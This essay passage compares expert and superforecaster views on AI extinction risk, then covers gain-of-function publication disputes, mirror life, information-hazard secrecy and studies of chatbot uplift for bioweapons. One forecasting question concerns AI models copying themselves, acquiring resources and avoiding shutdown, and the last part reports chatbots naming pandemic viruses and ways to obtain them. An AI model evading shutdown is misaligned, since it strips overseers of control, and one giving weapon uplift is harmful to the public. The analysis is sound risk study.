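The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer participants and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change either side's mind. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended many of them.

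Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, and most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

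Even that small convergence had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants understood each other well enough that, when asked for the other side's best arguments, each group produced a list close to the one its opponents gave. Sceptics stressed that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that killing everyone is very hard. Concerned participants replied that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside a more capable AI. The choice of starting point can determine the estimate of the risk. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with an even chance of happening, the risk is about 3%, but if survival requires five such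 steps, it is about 97%.

The groups also disagreed about which precedent to use. Sceptics relied on the world usually changing slowly, while concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought had a poor record of predicting the future. One reader of the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this difference may come from the positions themselves, because someone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. That seems right, but it doesn't make the theoretical arguments more reliable.

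### Questions that might settle it

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. The researchers tested the most promising ones that would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants said how likely the event was and what their estimate of AI risk would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what that estimate would be if it didn't.

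The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Even the answer to this question would settle little of the disagreement between one typical pair of participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

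| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of AI catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael's combined estimate of the chance that testers would find these abilities was 22%. Weighting the outcomes by that estimate gives an expected narrowing of the gap of roughly one percentage point, or about 5%. The gap would widen if the testers found the abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where the testers find nothing alarming and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

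A small result was partly inevitable, because someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Lewis applied the same rule to election forecasts. Even so, the sceptics' estimates would rise remarkably little after bad news. If AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would still put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%.

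Some of the most popular topics in the AI debate were useless as cruxes. The median member of either group would not have changed their forecast on learning whether American economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030, or whether the government would require developers to test their models before release.

Of the events covered by the 2030 questions, a change of mind among people they already trusted would shift participants' estimates most. For sceptics this meant superforecasters, and for the concerned group it meant well-known researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a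 sign that new evidence had appeared, which is reasonable. It also means each group would discount a warning or reassurance from the other's experts.

The two groups were closer on some longer-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

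### Who has been right so far

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table below, with figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

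| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A layperson who started with equal credence in the two groups' views of AI progress should therefore have raised their credence in the experts' view to about 79% on that result alone. The other three results add less evidence than independent results would, because faster progress in language models probably explains all of them.

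Experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. In both fields the experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only in the field that did change quickly.

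The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules.

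The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts on AI. In 2025 it asked them to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents could not reject all three, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could not say so.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The institute plans to watch one that asks whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts more strongly than the Olympiad result did, while a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly.

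### Benchmarks and extinction

The follow-up study shows why participants whose benchmark forecasts were more accurate are not necessarily more likely to be right about extinction. An estimate of catastrophe combines the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same figure for its arrival. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by that figure gives a rough chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists: 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives. A sceptic who became certain that it would arrive this century would only need to raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.13%.

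Benchmarks measure what a system can do, but they provide little evidence about whether it would develop goals that conflict with human survival, whether it could kill everyone, or whether people would stop it in time.

They are still some evidence, because the sceptics' case depends partly on how fast AI progresses. Several sceptics thought AI might well become dangerous enough to cause extinction, but not by 2100. If progress keeps exceeding their expectations, more of the harm they foresee over the next thousand years should fall within this century. That is a reason for sceptics to raise their estimates, though not necessarily to anywhere near 20%.

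The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This is a weak test because it covers only 38 questions, and only some of them are about AI. The questions that resolve in 2030 should improve it, but they still will not give Goldman's layperson a track record on extinction.

### What a layperson can infer

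One explanation for the disagreement is that the experts were unusually worried to begin with. Around 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute acknowledges that its experts were not a representative sample of their fields. If strong believers in AI risk mostly talked to people who shared their view, that could also explain why they overestimated how worried others were.

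But the experts did not simply repeat views common in that movement. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from the same cause. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, where expecting little to change is usually a good strategy. That habit could make them underestimate the chance of a major change.

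Another possibility is that the generalists did not know enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, writing that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI benchmarks support this explanation. The follow-up study is evidence against it, because sceptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and could state the opposing case well, barely changed their estimates. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is therefore unlikely to explain these sceptics' views, though they may still have lacked a specialist's intuition about the technology. However, the researchers had picked them for their low estimates, so they may have been harder to persuade than the average superforecaster.

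The best-supported explanation is that neither group has shown any skill at questions like these. Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. Some answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had thought more about probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

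The concerned participants in the follow-up study also had such problems. When they had ten minutes to consider the chance of existential catastrophe after two escalating AI disasters before 2030, their median estimate was 37%. Their median was 17% when they had about an hour for a similar question, lower than their estimate without any disasters.

If neither group has demonstrated skill, a layperson has no good reason to adopt the superforecasters' figure because of their success on other questions. Knowing how AI systems work does not give the experts authority on extinction either. Giving the two groups equal weight puts the probability of extinction from AI at about 1.7%, the average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Giving the experts only a tenth of the weight still puts it at about 0.64%. Mistrusting the experts therefore lowers the estimate less than one might expect,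 although either average is only as reliable as the two figures used to calculate it.

Many of the sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance. That may be true of whether governments should act at all. But if attention should be proportional to expected loss, a 25% chance would justify 25 times as much, so a funder choosing between AI and other dangers still needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

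## Bird flu research and mirror life: withholding or publishing the details

Participants in the forecasting tournament could at least read each other's reasons. Specialists in biological risk sometimes keep theirs private because they consider the details an information hazard. In 2011 a US advisory board wanted two teams of flu researchers to leave details out of their papers. By contrast, in 2024 a group of scientists published a 300-page report on the dangers of mirror life, which nobody can yet build.

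### Two studies of bird flu

H5N1 bird flu has rarely infected people but has killed roughly half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each had a paper awaiting publication about a version of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. This is gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines a gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Many such changes occur naturally, and US policy focuses on altered pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

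The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee that advises the government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* not publish the papers in full. NIH (2012) explained that the board had concluded the methods might let people who wished to do harm repeat the experiments. The board also worried about an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* describes the board's plan, under which the journals would print redacted versions and only selected scientists would get the rest.

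The board wanted to hide the method but not the threat. The public already knew which virus the teams had altered, which animals it could now spread between, and why that was worrying. But the case for redaction depended on how easily somebody else could repeat the work, which outsiders could not judge.

The World Health Organization advised full publication in February 2012, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported. At the end of March the board considered revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Kawaoka believed that members now better understood what the work meant for public health. In its statement, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012), the board also cited a new federal policy for reviewing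 such research. The Scientist reported that Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius and NIH director Francis Collins accepted the recommendation in April. The journals published both papers later that year.

The advisers who split 12–6 all had access to the manuscript, so secrecy cannot explain their disagreement. An outsider who deferred to the board would have opposed full publication in December and supported it in April. The vote also gave outsiders little idea of how large the risk was, because it was only about publishing, which a member could support while considering the research itself reckless.

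### US policy since 2012

After publication, people still disagreed about whether governments should fund such experiments. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order superseded it that month. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) raised the question of how research institutions that had prepared for the earlier rules should interpret the order. The order called for new restrictions within a few months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any.

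The restrictions finally came out on 28 July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for two categories of research. The first is "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists several, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent. The second category is research abroad that involves certain countries or organisations, or lacks adequate oversight. The NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

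In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the government would no longer fund work similar to the experiments whose results it cleared for publication in 2012. The professional society for American microbiologists has warned that the restrictions could hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Outsiders can hardly settle this dispute, because they would have to weigh outbreaks that the research might help to stop against an accident that might never happen.

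The new policy also takes more expertise to apply. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on the possible consequences of each project. Anyone can check whether a pathogen is on a list, but predicting what an experiment might produce takes specialist knowledge. A list includes only the dangers its compilers thought of, while the new rules can cover organisms that do not exist yet. Wain-Hobson points to a footnote that extends the ban to mirror organisms.

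### The mirror life warning

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids that form proteins are left-handed. A mirror organism would have left-handed DNA and right-handed amino acids. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their normal defences.

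In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should try to create a mirror organism. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), called for broad discussion. Stanford University (2024) says the group includes leading experts in immunology, ecology, evolutionary biology, planetary science, biosecurity, policymaking and synthetic biology. According to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, an account for general readers by McCarty and Moorhouse, the 300-page technical report published with the article claims that mirror organisms could spread quickly around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals extinct.

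The scientists who warned about mirror life could be open because the danger was distant. No one was close to building a complete mirror organism, so there was no working method to give away. The scientists had been sceptical themselves at first, and they wanted others to do more research and look for mistakes in their findings. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the fears are misplaced, and they expected this to hinder beneficial research very little. A short, unexplained warning would probably have failed to persuade the few laboratories that might one day attempt the work, because their scientists would want to know why they should stop.

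Most outsiders can't check 300 pages of biology, but publication still helps them. Specialists who had no part in the report can examine it, and outsiders can watch whether critics find errors and whether the authors answer them, which is one of Goldman's indicators. The 38 signatures are stronger evidence than they would be from a single field, because immunologists can vouch for the claims about infection and ecologists for the claims about spread. But the authors worked together, so the signatures don't count as 38 independent opinions.

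Their interests do not obviously explain the warning. The synthetic biologists among them were arguing against a project in their own field. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* names three of the authors as key staff and states that neither the institute nor the staff involved received any funding for the research. That removes funding as a motive for those three, though the statement does not cover authors who worked elsewhere.

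Several of the authors helped plan meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where scientists could examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the danger. The US footnote came 19 months after the warning. Wain-Hobson thinks it matches what many of the article's signatories wanted, but it applies only to research that the US government funds or oversees, so a foreign laboratory with its own money could still try to make mirror life. The government also gave up little, because scientists were still far from being able to create the forbidden organism.

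The flu researchers' experiments, by contrast, had already worked, and many scientists valued the results. This partly explains why the two groups chose differently. Redacting the H5N1 papers might have delayed an imitator, but the mirror life group had no method to redact because nobody knew how to make mirror life.

### The case for withholding

Even a warning that describes no method can do harm. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern that such weapons were simple to produce. Potential attackers can therefore learn from public warnings about biological risks, a problem that astronomers warning about asteroids do not have.

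In their guidance for newcomers to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian give a numerical example that they admit is contrived. Someone thinks of a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If that person keeps quiet, others will rediscover the design and make it widely known in ten years. Publishing it today would mean 30 years of exposure instead of 20, which raises the risk from this design by half. They conclude that the total risk could rise by 2.5 percentage points, but this treats 5% of the risk as a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the total risk were 10%, the design would account for half a percentage point of it, and publication would add a quarter of a point.

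The example also leaves out any defence. Suppose defenders who learn of the design could make it harmless within five years, and its discoverer could tell ten people who might build that defence. If each has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, there is a 60% chance that all ten keep it. The table below assumes that any leak happens immediately and makes the design public.

| Expected years of exposure out of the next 30 | If a defence takes five years | If no defence is possible |
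|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 5 | 20 |
| Publish today | 5 | 30 |
| Tell ten people | 2 | 24 |

Publishing is never better than silence here, because attackers and defenders learn of the design on the same day. Telling only a few defenders is best if they can build a defence, but otherwise silence is better. Bakerlee and Alexanian think that biological weaknesses are often much harder to fix than software bugs. They favour broad measures, such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment, which people can develop without knowing about any particular weapon. But they accept that it is sometimes right to tell a few people who could develop countermeasures.

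Silence helps only if attackers do not already know the design. If a state weapons programme had already found it in secret, silence would leave everyone exposed for 15 years (ten until the design became widely known and five more to build the defence). If the discoverer published today, they would be exposed for five.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

When David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts the case for existentially catastrophic pandemics, began writing about biological risk on his blog, he says he struggled to get anyone to tell him exactly what the risk was supposed to be. High-ranking effective altruists, including some who worked in biosecurity, told him that the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation, and they refused. One said they understood why he could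 not believe them without a detailed argument, and that they could live with his disbelief.

Thorstad was asking for much less than publication. The flu papers went to an official board before publication, and its members could report a verdict without revealing a method. In the example above, adding one independent reviewer to the ten confidants would raise the chance of a leak from 40% to 43%. That seems a modest increase in risk for an outside opinion, if the reviewer is as trustworthy as the others. Bakerlee and Alexanian would reply that trustworthiness is very hard to establish. They name Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, among the people who betrayed their employers' trust.

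A refusal to explain is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Responsible people who knew of a real danger would refuse, but so might people whose case was weak. If both would refuse about equally often, a refusal gives outsiders no reason to change their initial estimates. Secrecy can therefore preserve a disagreement in the way Garfinkel described for risks that nobody can analyse. Thorstad started out doubtful and remains so, while someone who started at 3% has heard nothing to lower that estimate.

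Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that calling "Info hazard!" ends a discussion by decree, since the reasons for secrecy may themselves be hazardous to share. According to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, whether a pandemic could cause extinction is a central question for funders comparing biological risk with AI risk, but thinking it through may itself produce dangerous ideas.

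Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that the effect on shared knowledge is "awful". They say they have still been able to set their own priorities mostly by looking at past weapons programmes and published gain-of-function research, and they suspect that such decisions rarely depend on the details of a speculative weapon. This is a good answer about whether pathogens could kill millions of people, but it is less convincing about extinction, because no past pandemic or weapons programme came close to causing it. An argument that a future pathogen could cause extinction has to include something new, which is what specialists are most reluctant to describe.

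Specialists also disagree about how much to reveal. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 biosecurity experts on this question. One would make such information public only when absolutely necessary. The experts are anonymous so that they can speak freely, but this also means readers cannot check their credentials or interests.

### Publishing only the total

Specialists could publish an estimate of the overall risk while keeping the scenarios behind it private. People interested in existential risk discussed this idea online after a sceptic challenged them to describe, with probabilities, one way a bioweapon or nuclear war could kill everyone. The sceptic thought that about 1,000 survivors might be enough for humanity to recover. Others objected that describing a biological scenario would be hazardous. One participant still supported communicating the overall level of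 risk. But when the sceptic asked for a figure, this participant, who was taking part in the forecasting tournament, would say only that the chance of extinction by 2045 was substantially higher than 1 in 10,000.

Funders can compare a single overall estimate of the risk with estimates for AI, and attackers learn almost nothing from it. But sceptics can't examine the reasoning behind it. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens, and nobody could work out why from the two numbers alone.

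Specialists could probably publish a little more, such as the probabilities behind their estimates, without describing a weapon. For example, an estimate of 0.5% might combine a 10% chance that someone releases a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible, a 50% chance that it spreads worldwide, and a 10% chance that too few people survive to recover. A sceptic who put the last figure at 0.1% would get a total of 0.005%. Both sides would then know that they disagree about survival, which depends on remote settlements and food supplies as well as on viruses. People who know about settlements and food supplies could help settle the disagreement without learning how to make a pathogen.

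A survey could also inform outsiders without revealing details. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* calls for a survey of experts who are not chosen because they are already worried. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $290 million for biosecurity and is particularly concerned about engineered pandemics. If most specialists consider that danger a fringe concern, some of this money may be better spent elsewhere. One commenter doubted that virologists would properly account for AI, which is a reason to survey several kinds of expert and report their answers separately.

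### The Cambridge citizens' board

Lay people can evaluate a technical risk when they have enough time and access to the evidence. In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed public hearings on Harvard's planned laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up a citizens' board. According to the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected a board of supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens because he feared it would create antagonism. His choices included a doctor and a public health nurse who was also a social worker. The council extended the moratorium by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts, and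 in early 1977 it adopted the board's advice to let the research proceed under federal guidelines with extra restrictions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. The members had months of time, published guidelines, and material from scientists on both sides, none of which is available to an outsider who wants to assess a secret weapon design.

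### Why AI caused more alarm than pathogens

Secrecy may also affect how much the public worries. In *Why we're scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks*, an essay for Vox, Kelsey Piper (2023) asked why research that makes pathogens more dangerous had met with "a big collective shrug". She had argued for years that AI might end civilisation and was pleased that people were finally discussing it, but she thought that pathogen research might do the same. She also thought it should be easier to stop, because only a few laboratories were doing it, while many companies were developing AI for a potentially huge market.

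Piper's answer, which she admits is not very satisfying, is that big changes in a country's priorities often depend on chance. If someone had found the 9/11 hijackers in time, the world would look radically different. If other people had held key government posts when Covid-19 began, Americans would know more about its origins and might be more willing to demand safer laboratories.

Matt Ridley (2023), in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI*, made a similar comparison that November and claimed there was almost no debate about regulating high-risk virology. That goes too far, because officials and scientists had been arguing about it since at least the H5N1 dispute and had already paused funding once. Piper wrote, more accurately, that people were working to improve the rules, but largely in the background and without a public outcry.

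Ord gives one rival explanation, which is that ChatGPT and the systems that followed were released to the public, so people could try them for themselves. Few people outside a laboratory have contact with an altered virus. Ord's explanation accounts for the timing of the alarm better than chance does, because an impressive chatbot was likely to be released sooner or later, by one company or another.

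The people raising the alarm differed too. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* says that in January 2023 its editors expected to struggle to get anyone outside a small community to take AI risk seriously. Within months, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had publicly stated their concern, and the British prime minister had called AI an existential risk. To a layperson, eminent researchers warning about their own technology are more persuasive than its rivals would be. Some virologists, such as Wain-Hobson, have also warned about research in their own field, but the American microbiologists' society has argued that restrictions could do harm.

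Dread explains less, because an engineered plague is at least as dreadful as a runaway AI. Slovic's other cluster, unfamiliarity, fits better, since AI was new to most people in 2023, whereas they had just lived through a pandemic. Piper herself mentions another cause, more specific than chance: Covid-19 restrictions became so unpopular that warnings about another pandemic often met with hostility.

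Secrecy probably also contributed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky could write in *Time* that everyone on Earth would die, and a reporter read his words to the White House press secretary. Specialists in biological risk who follow guidance like Bakerlee and Alexanian's, by contrast, avoid describing new threats. But critics of gain-of-function research could talk openly about laboratory leaks, and the H5N1 papers had been public since 2012, so secrecy can be only part of the explanation.

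Later events partly support Piper's view that it matters who happens to be in office. Officials who considered gain-of-function research unacceptably risky took over key posts in 2025, and the ban followed in 2026. Wain-Hobson says the government published it "without fanfare". By then, politicians had given pathogen research a good deal of priority, as Piper had wanted, but it had not alarmed the public as AI had.

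## Claims that chatbots help people make biological weapons

Piper treated AI and pathogens as rivals for the public's concern, but both figure in the warning that chatbots might teach people with no scientific training to make biological weapons. The dispute is about uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with other sources of help such as a search engine. Judging uplift requires knowing how hard viruses are to work with and what future AI models will be able to do. Few people know both, so even virologists and machine-learning researchers are laypeople on part of the question. Even so, the warning reached the US Senate in July 2023, before anyone had published a controlled test of it.

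### The classroom and the Senate

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four dangerous viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. According to the abstract, once scientists credibly identify a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, chatbots will make it widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training.

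Soice and colleagues were more cautious in the rest of the paper. They thought smallpox, one of the four viruses, would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but was out of reach for non-scientists. They considered the other three much less certain to cause one, and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. They called the exercise qualitative and "not a rigorous set" of experiments. No group worked without a chatbot, so nobody could tell how much an hour with a search engine would have turned up. They still recommended that outside experts test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from their training data, and that companies that make DNA to order screen every request.

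A month later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. He said AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from current progress, he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

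Amodei also explained why he had concentrated on biology. He believed that AI might one day threaten all of humanity, but thought this danger was too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach directly. He suggested they address more imminent risks first, partly as practice. A terrorist with a virus is easier to imagine than a machine with the wrong goals, and governments already have agencies that deal with weapons.

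*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes an even more vivid demonstration for officials that year. Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container to a government building next to the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic "if properly assembled". Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The tubes helped officials picture the danger, but not judge how hard the assembly would be, which was the main point in dispute.

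### An audit of the citations

The blogger 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* (2023) checks the evidence behind a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly for anyone to download and modify. 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological weapons and asked whether a person could easily find the same information without a chatbot. 1a3orn also asked whether a lack of information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon, as opposed to a lack of equipment, materials or practical skill.

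None of the cited works answered both questions. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of them, but outsiders could not see the data, and Anthropic had described the effects as "likely small today". *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems for tasks such as designing proteins. It leaves open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. Most of the other evidence traced back to the MIT exercise. Goldman's rule about headcounts also applies to citations, because ten papers that rely on one classroom exercise are little better evidence than the exercise alone.

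Almost all the papers that 1a3orn criticised had funding from Open Philanthropy, and 1a3orn accused the grantmaker of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were. Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded work arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. This funding is good evidence against that accusation, although the audited paper does not seem to have cited the work.

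Other commenters objected that the policy paper was about future models and stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing ones were too risky. 1a3orn replied that the paper made recommendations for now even though its factual claims concerned models that might be far in the future. An employee of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, added that specialists had evidence they considered an information hazard. 1a3orn answered that anyone seeking new laws based on secret evidence should be above reproach in the evidence they do show, and should pay critics to examine it.

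The audit was right that the public evidence in 2023 was poor, but it did not show that Amodei's forecast was wrong, because hardly anyone had run experiments that could have tested the forecast.

### What each kind of test can show

Researchers have since run several kinds of test, and non-specialists can easily mistake a result from one for a result from another.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
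|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests, in which a model answers experts' questions | The model has information that most people lack | Whether a novice could use the information |
| Planning tests, in which experts grade written plans made with and without a chatbot | The chatbot improves plans on paper | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trials, in which people attempt safe practical tasks | The chatbot improves practical skill | Whether the person could get materials, avoid detection and cause mass harm |
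| Records of real attacks | How often people have tried, and with what results | What people will try with new tools |

In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, each published a planning test with a comparison group, which the MIT exercise had lacked. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with chatbots and those of teams with only the internet. A critic objected that the chatbots still had their safeguards on, so the result might not apply to open models. OpenAI's test found that GPT-4 gave users only a marginal advantage over ordinary searches, according to Hiebert in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* These results supported the sceptics, but they also matched Amodei's testimony, since he had said the danger was two or three years away.

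In early 2025 SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. Many experts had expected a lack of this tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up through practice and rarely write down, to keep stopping amateurs from making biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

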